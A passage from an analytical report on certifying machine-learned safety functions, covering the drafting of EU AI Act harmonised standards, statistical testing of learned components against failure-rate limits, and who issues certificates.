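If *x* has a closeness of 0.5 to two recorded conditions and is far from all the others, α is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. *x* belongs to the domain if α reaches a chosen threshold. This method captures combinations that experts might forget to write down, but it can only reproduce what somebody recorded. If the factory never recorded the night shift, the domain would exclude it, even though people work beside the robot at night.

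The sectors also agree that data need their own requirements and that developers must monitor the system after release. Ullrich and colleagues write that if monitoring shows an assumption no longer holds, developers can narrow the conditions of use or change the model. The National Academies add that existing rules on software updates, many of which already require new tests after a change, will also have to cover retrained models.

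The industries differ most in what they count as good enough. Aviation starts with a target for the whole aircraft. In large airliners, a failure that would cause a crash should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and engineers must work out how much of that risk a learned component may contribute. For machinery, IEC 61508 provides target failure rates. Carmakers and medical device manufacturers largely set their own criteria, subject to review by the relevant authority.

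The National Academies want general AI standards and sector-specific standards to fit together better. Sectors should be able to share standards for data and monitoring because their datasets can have similar gaps. A factory's images may omit the night shift, for example, and a medical dataset may omit one hospital's scanner. A single permitted failure rate would make less sense because sectors differ in how much time they have to correct an error. A radiologist may look at a scan again, and a patient may have another scan next year, but a worker whom a camera misses has about half a second to avoid injury.

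## How Europe's AI standards are written, and by whom

Nearly all of the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act are still drafts. Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write them. CEN covers most products and services, and CENELEC covers electrical engineering. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, from 34 countries. In June 2021 the two associations set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21.

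The committee's work most directly affects products still regulated by the Act itself, such as a program that marks suspected tumours. Its choices will probably also affect the factory's camera, through the matching requirements that the Commission must write for machinery.

### From request to citation

A harmonised standard goes through six stages:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that lists the legal requirements to cover. For the AI Act, the European Commission named ten areas, including data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
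2. Experts in a working group write a draft. Each expert joins through a national standards body, which runs a "mirror committee" to settle the country's position. Luxembourg's has 28 delegates, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a government data sheet.
3. National bodies open the draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone in a member country may comment. Each national body also votes on the draft.
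4. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text. Larger countries' votes count for more.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. Every member must adopt it as a national standard.
6. The Commission compares the standard with the law. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and only then does the presumption of conformity begin.

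The experts in a working group try to reach consensus, which in standards work means that no important group keeps up a serious objection. A text can therefore pass even if some members dislike it.

The European Commission observes the drafting but does not take part in it. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it counted seven of its officials as observers in JTC 21, none of them with a vote. For the final review, it uses a checklist under which requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests must be reproducible. A requirement such as "The camera shall reliably detect persons" would fail on both counts. A precise, repeatable test with a lax pass mark might be accepted, because the Act sets no figure to compare that mark with.

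A member state or the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, as France did to one for ride-on lawnmowers. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### The European committee and the international one

ISO and IEC have their own AI committee, SC 42, which sits under their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1. By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 documents and was working on 48 more, while JTC 21 had published 18 and was working on 35. The functional safety specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 is an SC 42 project.

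Under agreements with the international bodies, CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard unchanged or develop one jointly with them. The draft logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is a joint project that SC 42 leads. Sharing a standard saves work and lets a company that sells in both Europe and Japan follow one text instead of two.

In 2024, JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC. It cited the specific European context, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce.

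The Commission ruled that the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 could not support the AI Act's rules on quality management, partly because "risk" means something different in each. A company can treat a lawsuit over a missed tumour as a risk to itself and insure against it, but the insurance does nothing for the patient, whose health the Act is meant to protect. JTC 21's draft on risk management therefore excludes risks to organisations.

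### Missed deadlines and the October 2025 measures

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act's final text appeared, so the experts began work on requirements that could still change. They missed their April 2025 deadline. In June, according to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission revised the request and extended the deadline to August, but the experts missed that deadline as well.

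When JTC 21 met in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) counts around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries at that meeting, so presumably too few of them could write the technical text. Disagreement also took time, as the working group on risk management had to consider more than 400 requests to reopen points in its draft.

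By then, the technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC had intervened twice. On 30 September they stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. In mid-October they adopted two stronger measures, described in the November issue of the ETUC newsletter. Small groups of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a public enquiry ended in a positive vote, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without the formal vote that normally follows.

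Some of the committee's experts protested. According to the law firm CMS, the critics argue that a smaller drafting group and compressed steps weaken consensus. The committee's chair responded with an implementation plan that took the concerns into account.

The standards bodies defended the decision as exceptional and temporary in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They pointed out that each draft would still go to its full working group for final comments and then to a public enquiry. This fairly answers the charge of secrecy, but experts who previously controlled a text would now only comment on it.

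According to the same statement, if CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, they will address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. Suppose a hospital notices that a draft would let a manufacturer test its scan reader without any images from older scanners. The hospital could report the gap during the enquiry, and the standard could still be published with the gap in it. Unless the Commission refused to cite that version, manufacturers could rely on it until a revision arrived.

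### EN 18286 and the unfinished drafts

EN 18286, which sets requirements for the quality management systems of companies that provide high-risk AI, was the first standard to be finished. Its working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025. The enquiry ran from 30 October to 22 January, and 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment alongside the national bodies, as Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

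CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records its citation in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Some accounts give October as the publication date, probably because of the citation. Because the standard has been cited, a company that follows it can now claim a presumption of conformity, but only with the quality management duties in Article 17 of the Act, which will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

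EN 18286 makes rather little difference to a patient, because it is a management-system standard and does not limit how many tumours a manufacturer's program may miss. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) nevertheless says, "This standard changes everything".

The other standards were still in development in October 2026. The table combines Portail Qualité's list from July with the committee's newsletters and, for risk management, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

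| Subject | Draft | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to national bodies for enquiry in May 2026; Germany's public enquiry closed on 11 November |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | In development in July 2026, as three parts instead of one |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 in the 2025 plan | Enquiry planned for February 2026; absent from the July list |
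| Tests for computer vision | prEN 18281 | Working draft in December 2025; in development in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Sent back for redrafting in late 2025 after a Commission review; in development in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development in July 2026 |
| Data | prEN 18284 | In development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Enquiry planned for February 2026; in development in July 2026 |

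The draft on accuracy and robustness matters most for a function that can kill, and its status is the least clear. By July 2026 the number 18229-2 belonged to a draft on transparency. Portail Qualité lists no draft on accuracy and robustness. It lists only major projects, so the omission does not show that JTC 21 dropped the work, but it is hard to see why such a draft would not count as major.

The draft on computer vision comes closest to meeting the factory's needs. It covers how to measure the quality of a vision system's results, which could let two laboratories count the camera's misses the same way, though someone would still have to decide how many misses are acceptable.

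The risk management draft leaves that decision to the provider. According to the scope that DIN publishes, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The third premise of the argument for certification is that law and standards can state requirements that fit learned functions. Unless the accuracy draft or a standard for a particular product supplies a number, that premise will hold for data and records but fail for performance.

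### Can private committees carry public authority?

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a case about crushed stone supplied for a youth centre in Dublin, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private associations write them. The Court relied partly on the Commission's control of the process, and the Commission now makes the same argument. The Commission requests the standards, monitors the drafting and reviews the result before citing it.

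In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. By the group's own count that year, companies and consultancies made up just over half of JTC 21's members. The Commission cited a questionnaire in reply, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half.

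Neither figure is conclusive, because people chose whether to answer the questionnaire, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with industrial clients. Outsiders can't check this, since even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

Headcounts also leave out the cost of taking part. In slides for a standards event, ETUC (2026) complained that only "professional" standardisers could afford it. A technology company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years. Unions can give a formal opinion on a draft, but ETUC described this power as having "limited teeth". Only the national bodies can vote, and ETUC does not have enough experts to send one to each of the 34 mirror committees.

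The EU tries to correct the imbalance. It pays the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for all their standards work, not only on AI. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms and also receives EU money, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which gives it real influence over some of the most important texts.

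The Commission adds that companies should be central to the work because they have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. This argument is convincing for questions such as how to store a log or keep test images separate from training images, but much weaker for choices about who bears the risk.

Suppose one version of the factory's camera misses one approach in a million, whoever is approaching. Another misses one in two million overall, but one in a hundred thousand when the person uses a wheelchair. The second version would injure fewer people in total, but it would be ten times as likely to miss a wheelchair user. Measuring these rates accurately gives an engineer no special authority to choose between the versions.

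Public authority therefore seems defensible where lawmakers have made the choice and a committee works out how to measure compliance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act divides the work roughly this way, using a "careful and competent" driver as the benchmark. The EU's AI Act has no comparable benchmark, and the Commission's review of a standard cannot supply one later, because it only compares the standard with the Act.

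### Access to the texts and the meetings

Standards bodies pay for much of their work by selling standards. DIN charges at least €173.40 for the risk management draft, although it lets registered users read drafts online during an enquiry. Charging for a voluntary document is harder to justify when the document has legal effects.

Carl Malamud, an American campaigner for free access to legal texts, took this argument to the EU's courts. His organisation, Public.Resource.Org, and an Irish group, Right to Know, had asked the Commission for four standards on toy safety, and the Commission had refused. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them, because they formed part of EU law.

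The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but it holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when cited. By that reasoning, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 from the Commission since October 2026, but the ruling does not cover the drafts. The Commission also argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

That argument makes sense for a draft, which is close to the standard they sell, but little sense for a list of a meeting's attendees and their employers, which can't substitute for the standard. When Corporate Europe Observatory requested the experts' affiliations and one working group's minutes, the Commission said it did not hold them.

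The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that the inquiry found no maladministration. In her decision of 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards and is working to involve civil society. She encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. The Ombudsman had pointed out in an April letter that the 2024 judgment left open whether the public interest might also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. After the decision, a patient still cannot find out who proposed a lenient clause in a standard.

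### The burden on small firms

In the OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel draw on interviews with 23 organisations about the AI Act's standards. They consider the price of standards unjustifiable and the timetable a serious problem, especially for smaller companies.

Buying the standards is probably the smaller part of the expense. If a scan reader's manufacturer bought ten standards at the price of the German draft, it would pay less than €2,000. It would pay far more for engineers to read them, collect the missing data and prepare the files. A large manufacturer can spread that cost over many products, but a start-up may have only one.

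Standards can also reduce the burden, as the Commission argues. Without a standard, the start-up must work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" data means and then persuade a notified body that it is right. A clear standard would define the term for everyone, but if the standard is vague, the start-up would have to pay for a consultant to interpret it as well as for the document itself.

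The EU subsidises participation in standards work as well as compliance. Its StandICT programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts, or roughly €8,000 each, for work in international standards bodies. That would pay for some travel, but it would not compensate a ten-person company for an engineer's time away over several years of drafting.

### Standardising too early or too late

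A standard can prescribe a method before anyone knows whether it works. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, all meant to protect neural networks against images altered to fool them. They broke six completely and a seventh in part. If a harmonised standard had prescribed one of those seven, manufacturers could have used it and claimed a presumption of conformity, and an authority that knew of the flaw would have had to prove that their products were unsafe.

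Lawmakers postponed the Act's duties partly because the standards were missing, so patients and workers wait longer for protection. A company that would prefer weaker rules can therefore gain from slow committee work. The system is badly designed because it rewards delay, though nothing suggests that anyone in JTC 21 delayed deliberately.

If a standards committee stalls, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act, which also give a presumption of conformity. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It also said it might issue guidance in the meantime.

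Early standards do the least harm where good practice is already stable. Separating training data from test data, recording which version of a model is running and reporting results for each group of users will still make sense when today's networks are obsolete. Prescribing techniques for making a network robust calls for more caution. A late standard for these techniques is better than a bad one, because a company without a standard must still argue that its product is safe.

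A permitted failure rate should be set early, because it depends on how much harm people will tolerate, which changes much more slowly than the design of neural networks. An authority could set the rate for a scan reader or a robot's camera now and let manufacturers choose how to reach it. JTC 21 has instead finished a standard for company management before settling on any figure for product performance.

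## Testing a learned function against a required performance

Suppose an authority ruled that the factory's camera may miss at most one approach in a thousand. The fourth premise of the argument for certification is that someone can find out whether a given camera meets that limit.

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Bernhard Nessler, Sepp Hochreiter and Thomas Doms defend this premise on the condition that the examiner tests the finished model on random samples. Nobody can calculate in advance what training will produce, and a model that handles three or four inputs correctly may fail on another that lies among them. The examiner can learn how often the model fails only by testing it and counting the failures, as medical researchers do with a new drug.

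The authors call performance shown this way functional trustworthiness. It has three elements:

1. A definition of the application domain that is precise enough for someone to draw random samples from it.
2. Minimum performance requirements that come out of a risk analysis.
3. A statistical test of those requirements on fresh, independent samples.

TÜV AUSTRIA has since built the second edition of its audit catalogue around these elements (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, 2025).

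### Defining what to sample

"Detects people near the robot" is too vague to define a domain that anyone could sample. Schweighofer and colleagues ask for a description of where and how the system will work, the technical conditions its inputs must meet, and a sampling procedure that an outsider could repeat. For the camera, the technical conditions might cover the lens, mounting height and light level. Sampling might mean choosing random moments across every shift for three months and recording the next approach after each one.

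The sampling procedure can change the score. In an example from Schweighofer and colleagues, a system inspects painted metal parts for scratches, and 80% of the parts are blue and 20% red. If inspectors pick parts at random, a system that judges only the blue parts correctly scores 80%. If they pick equal numbers of each colour, the same system scores 50%, and any system that scores 80% must judge at least 60% of the red parts correctly. Inspectors can therefore use random sampling to estimate how many mistakes the system will make in the factory, and equal sampling to check whether it neglects a colour.

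The same thing could happen with the robot. Suppose that one approach in 5,000 is by a wheelchair user, and that the camera misses all of these and nothing else. Its overall miss rate is a fifth of the limit, but it gives wheelchair users no protection. A random sample of 3,000 approaches would probably include none of theirs. The remedy is a separate requirement for wheelchair users and a separate sample of their approaches, but somebody has to foresee the need for these beforehand.

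Developers often get the domain wrong. The typical mistakes that Schweighofer and colleagues list from their audits include training and testing a system only on data from German-speaking countries when the product is meant for all of Europe, and imitating difficult operating conditions with image filters instead of photographing them.

Even a careful definition can be disputed. "Workers in ordinary clothing" may or may not include someone in a motorcycle helmet. Schweighofer and colleagues would settle such cases by asking how an average informed user would read the definition, a test taken from product liability law. That is sensible, but two laboratories could still draw different samples. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Requirements and Proposed Solutions for the Assessment of AI Systems*, a position paper from November 2023, criticised the EU's work on "representative" data because different testing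 organisations might assess the same system differently. The company's own method reduces that problem but does not remove it.

### From a risk to a threshold

In ordinary risk management, engineers treat the likelihood of a failure as a fact about the equipment. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms want them to treat a learned function's failure rate as a target, which the risk analysis sets and the developers must reach. They don't work through a case. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does so for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a "No Entry" sign:

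1. A missing warning counts as a minor failure, because the pilots are also looking out for signs. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure about once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. Engineers divide this allowance among the parts that could cause the failure. The sign detector may fail in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.
3. The network examines 12 successive images during an approach, and the software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them.
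4. If the network misses the sign in one image out of ten, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of seven or more misses in 12 images is about 0.00005. The allowance is 0.0002.

Combining the images provides most of the required performance, so the network has to recognise the sign in only 90% of images, which is an easy target for a modern network.

The assumption that the images are independent is weak, because glare that hides a sign in one video image will probably hide it in the next. If the network always missed all 12 images or none, the detector would fail at one sign in ten, 500 times the allowance. Pai concedes that the images are not independent, but argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting a requirement, though not for verifying that it is met, so verification has to use real sequences.

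This defence only partly works, because a network could meet the 90% target on single images while the whole detector missed far too many signs. It would be safer to test the detector on complete approaches to signs, since the allowance is for complete taxi operations. The test would require about 15,000 approaches without a failure. For the same reason, a test of the factory's camera should count approaches rather than images. The approaches should also involve many people, since 3,000 approaches by the same twenty workers are weak evidence of how the camera would perform with anyone else.

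### How many trials are enough

A statistical test starts from the assumption that the system is not good enough and measures how often such a system would do this well by luck. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must be right at least 90% of the time and gets 94 of 100 test cases right. A classifier with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least that well 11.7% of the time (*p* = 0.117). This is above the usual limit of 5%, so the result is not enough to show that the classifier meets the requirement. If the classifier gets 188 of 200 right, which is also 94%, the figure falls to 3.2% (*p* = 0.032) and it passes.

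For the camera, the simplest test is to require no misses at all. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent approaches without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A camera exactly at the limit of one in a thousand should have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 approaches without a miss would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below one in a thousand. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed is three divided by the permitted rate. If the test plan allows one miss, the number rises to about 4,700.

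This test rejects many good cameras along with the bad ones. A camera that misses one approach in 2,000 is twice as good as the limit requires, yet it would complete 2,995 approaches without a miss only 22% of the time. Even a camera ten times better than the limit would fail about one test in four. A failed test therefore does not prove that the camera is bad, and developers need either a camera that is much better than the limit or a larger test.

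Estimating a failure rate closely takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. If the estimate may be off by at most ε, except with probability δ, a standard bound that holds for any distribution of inputs gives the sample size:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets ε at 0.012 and δ at 0.001 for the sign detector and calculates that 26,393 independent images are needed. Halving ε would quadruple that number.

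### Leaked answers and repeated attempts

All these calculations assume that the test cases are new to the model and to the people who built it. If information about the test cases has reached the training process, the result is invalid. Such data leakage can be hard to spot.

Schweighofer and colleagues describe a network that learned to detect pneumonia from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from only 30,805 patients. The researchers divided the images at random, so the same patients appeared in both the training and test sets, and the network could do well on the test by memorising features of the patient. When the researchers later kept each patient's images in one set, performance fell. The camera's developers would make the same mistake if they put alternate images from one video into the training and test sets.

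Leakage can also happen when the training and test sets share no images. Developers may rescale all their data using an average that includes the test cases, or an engineer may look through the test set and then adjust the design. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms count engineers' knowledge of the test set as leakage too.

For this reason, they reject a fixed official test set for certification and want examiners to draw the test samples after training has finished. A fixed set would let buyers compare manufacturers' scores on the same images, but once sales depended on it, information about it would get into training, if only because manufacturers would learn from each failed attempt. Something similar happened with car emissions, where the laboratory test followed a known routine. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the routine and cut emissions only during the test, as US regulators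 announced in 2015.

Fresh samples cost more and make two products harder to compare. A laboratory could keep a secret test set for comparisons and change it often, but a fresh sample would still be needed as well, because results on the secret set would not show how a camera performs in a particular factory.

Repeated testing creates another problem even when every sample is fresh. If a developer submits 20 inadequate versions of the camera, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each version then has a 0.25% chance of passing by luck, and the number of approaches it must complete without a miss doubles to about 6,000.

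Schweighofer and colleagues also apply this kind of correction when a system has several performance requirements. That seems stricter than necessary if the system has to pass every test. A camera that falls short on wheelchair users has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing them all. The correction is needed when one success among several attempts is enough, or when the certificate presents each requirement as proven separately.

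### Failures too rare to test for

The method works well for a limit of one in a thousand. But if the camera is the only thing that keeps the arm from striking a worker, SIL 2 would require it to miss fewer than one approach in ten million. The table assumes ten approaches an hour, 24 hours a day.

| Permitted misses | Approaches without a miss | Time at one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30 hours |
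| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 12 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 342 years |

The last row is the same as a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours. At that rate, the chance of no failure in *t* hours is e^(−*t*/1,000,000), which drops to 5% only after about 3 million hours.

This problem is older than machine learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered flight software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would fail about once in ten billion hours, which is more than a million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years, on average, to see a single failure.

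They also examined whether testers could fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from six experimental programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that needed fixing would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If all testers know about a system is that it has run for a certain time without failing, they can give it only about an even chance of running that long again.

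Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested on each one quickly, so that years of use fit into a short test. For a system with one input a day and tests that take a tenth of a second, they calculate that testing to the one-in-a-billion target would take 1.3 years. A computer can replay stored images to a learned function very fast, but each approach to the robot has to happen once before anyone can replay it, and running the same recording again gives no new evidence.

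A program that marks suspected tumours is easier to test than a camera that is a worker's only protection. Human readers miss a noticeable share of cancers, so a program that misses a few per cent might still be useful. A few hundred or a few thousand confirmed cases would be enough to test that limit, and hospitals already have large archives of scans. The fourth premise is therefore sound for the tumour program but not for the camera.

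In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo, the largest American operator, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025 and was adding about two million a week, so it has probably passed 275 million since. But by then at least two people had died in crashes in which another vehicle ran into a Waymo car. If those deaths count, the same confidence requires about 580 million miles. Evidence on injuries accumulates faster because injuries are more common. Waymo reports about 90%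 fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have in the same areas.

So road experience can eventually supply evidence that testing before sale cannot. But pedestrians shared the streets with these cars while the evidence was being gathered, and the operator changed its software during that time.

### Getting by with fewer tests

Designers can lower the performance required of the network by adding other protections. The limit for Pai's sign detector was lenient because the pilots were the main protection. A laser scanner could stop the robot's arm when the camera missed someone. If the camera misses one approach in 1,000 and the scanner misses one in 10,000, both would miss the same approach only once in ten million. Engineers could test each device in a reasonable time.

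That multiplication is again valid only if the two devices fail independently. Suppose dust in the air affects both, so that the scanner fails in one of every hundred cases where the camera does. The pair would then miss one approach in 100,000, a hundred times as many as if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli raise this objection to backup software written by separate teams, and point out that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. Showing that two devices almost never fail together takes as many trials as testing a single device to the same limit. A laser scanner is at least a better backup for the camera than a second network, because it works on a different physical principle and isn't trained on the same images.

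A monitor can also check the network itself. Schweighofer and colleagues require developers to detect inputs outside the application domain and to have a fallback, such as stopping the arm if the image looks unfamiliar or the network is uncertain. The developers must define the unusual situations, collect samples of each and test the detector on them. Such a detector can still miss errors, because the network may be wrong with high confidence about an ordinary image of a crouching worker. A monitor that is too sensitive will repeatedly stop the arm when there is no danger.

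Engineers can protect a system more reliably when they know every right answer. Christensen and colleagues study "safety nets" for aircraft collision avoidance, which pair a network with a lookup table. Engineers run the network on every point of a grid of possible encounters and store the right advice wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the system checks the table first and uses the network only if the table has no entry.

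In the version for horizontal manoeuvres, the networks were correct at 99.65% of grid points, and the table corrected the rest. The networks and table together took up less than 5 megabytes, small enough for existing aircraft computers. The combined system is correct at every grid point whichever network the engineers choose, because a less accurate network only makes the table longer.

The guarantee covers only the grid points, but real encounters fall between them, and the system rounds each to the nearest one. The horizontal version also assumes that both aircraft fly at a single fixed speed. Nobody could build such a table for the factory's camera.

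Evidence from before the test can help too. Suppose experts have good reason to be 90% sure that the camera's miss rate is negligible, and think there is a 10% chance that it is one in 1,000. After 3,000 approaches without a miss, that 10% falls to about 0.6%. But if the possible miss rate is one in 100,000 instead, the same test lowers the 10% only to 9.7%. For very rare failures, nearly all the confidence has to come from the experts' opinion before the test. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining different kinds of evidence raises the reliability that engineers can justify, but not to the level required.

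The best way to get such evidence may be to run the camera in many factories while light curtains still control the robots. A thousand cameras would collect 3 million hours in about four months, and the light curtains would record when somebody came near. No worker would depend on the cameras during the test. The manufacturer would have to leave the network unchanged, though, and the factories would have to resemble those where the camera will later work without light curtains.

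Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets its specification, so it does not rely on sampling. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that it is practical only for systems designed with proof in mind. Large neural networks are not designed that way. Engineers may be able to prove that a network gives the same answer for a slightly darker version of a given photograph, but this does not show that the answer was right, or that the next worker will look like anyone in the photographs.

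None of these replies is enough to defend the fourth premise for a camera that works alone, but they suggest a way to avoid relying on it. If a factory keeps a second, different protection, it can set a testable limit for the camera.

### The complaint about the AI Act

In a paper written while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms complained that the draft demanded a huge volume of documents but "grossly fails to define any level of testable quality requirements". They wrote that a procedure that created false trust in badly tested systems would be "at best naive and at worst grossly negligent". TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells audits, later demanded that regulators avoid purely document-based reviews of risky systems. It dismissed the fear that thorough tests would cost too much, saying that its own audits had stayed within an economically justifiable scope, but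 it gave no figures.

The Commission's 2021 proposal, like Article 9 of the final Act, already required testing against thresholds fixed in advance, so the complaint is overstated in that respect. But it is correct that neither text sets the level of those thresholds or requires a random sample drawn after training. A manufacturer could therefore test the camera on convenient images and produce an impressive file.

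They also criticize the rules on training data, because developers often need to make their data unrepresentative on purpose, for instance by adding thousands of images of crouching workers, and because a perfectly representative training set does not guarantee a fair or accurate model. They are right that it doesn't, and only a test of the finished model can show whether it is fair and accurate. But rules on training data can still help examiners decide what to test. An examiner who sees that the training set contains no wheelchair users knows to ask for an extra sample of them, which a random test of 3,000 approaches would probably never have led the examiner to do.

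Lawmakers still have good reasons for flexible wording, since no single figure would suit every product and statutes are slow to change. Schweighofer and colleagues, writing after the Act's adoption, describe it more mildly as providing only "broad guidelines" that standards must still fill in.

However, a law can be strict about method without setting a numerical threshold. Since 1962, US law has required drug makers to show through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug works, but it sets no minimum size for the benefit. The AI Act could similarly have required a defined domain, a threshold justified by the risk and a test on fresh random samples, while leaving the threshold's value to standards for each product. This is close to the paper's proposal, and the paper's comparison with drug trials supports it. It would not have solved the problem of very rare failures, but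 it would have made it harder to present good documentation as proof that a camera performs well.

### Systems that are hard to sample

The test applies to one fixed set of weights. If a system keeps learning in use, the examiner has tested a version that no longer exists. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms accept that no test can establish in advance how such a system will behave. (Updates to a fixed model raise a milder version of the same problem, since each new version needs its own test.)

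Reinforcement learning makes testing harder even after the developer has frozen the learned function, because the system's own choices determine what it encounters. If a new version of a delivery robot has learned to cut through a car park, it will meet reversing cars that the old version never saw, so situations recorded with the old version are no longer a fair sample. Examiners can instead treat each complete delivery as one trial and count the failures. Thousands of real deliveries are expensive. Simulated ones are cheaper, but the paper requires real-world data because simulated results depend on how closely the simulator matches the street.

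Random sampling also cannot test how well a system resists deliberate attacks. An attacker looks for the rare input that makes the system fail, and a low average failure rate does not measure how hard that input is to find. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore require a separate test, in which examiners attack the model with the best available methods.

For general-purpose models, such as those behind chat assistants, an examiner can sample typical first questions and measure how often the answers are correct, according to Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms. But users who dislike an answer rephrase the question and try again, a little as an attacker would, and the conversation can go almost anywhere. Nobody can write down a sampling procedure for everything people might ask. Schweighofer and colleagues leave the assessment of models with no specific intended use to future research, and leave open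 whether examiners should check a model's intermediate reasoning as well as its final answer.

The difficulty comes more from the breadth of use than from the type of model. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model for one task, such as sorting chest scans by urgency, can specify the patients, the scanners and the permitted error rate, and test the model as it would any other scan reader. The result would not apply when a nurse asks the same model about a drug dose.

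## Certificates: what is checked, by whom, and what the result attests

A worker beside the robot will never test its camera with 3,000 approaches, so the worker has to depend on a report from someone who has. A certificate is such a report. The fifth premise of the argument for certification begins with the claim that an independent body can attest that a system meets its requirements. Whether it can depends on what the body examined, which varies widely between certificates.

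### Who examines the camera, and who examines the examiner

Assessors call an examination first-party if the maker does it, second-party if the buyer does it and third-party if an outside body does it. Each knows things the others don't. The maker knows every design decision and every version that failed. A factory buying the product knows its own lighting, overalls and night shift. The outside body has seen other manufacturers' products and has less reason to want this one to pass. Only the outside body's statement counts as a certificate, but a factory that ran a trial on its own floor could learn things about its workers' safety that no certificate would cover.

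An accreditation body checks whether an outside certifier is competent. Its assessors read the certifier's procedures, question the staff and usually watch them carry out a real audit. They apply ISO/IEC 17065 to bodies that certify products, ISO/IEC 17021-1 to those that certify management systems and ISO/IEC 17024 to those that certify people. Accreditation covers only a stated scope. A company accredited to certify machine guards may sell certificates for neural networks, but those certificates are not accredited.

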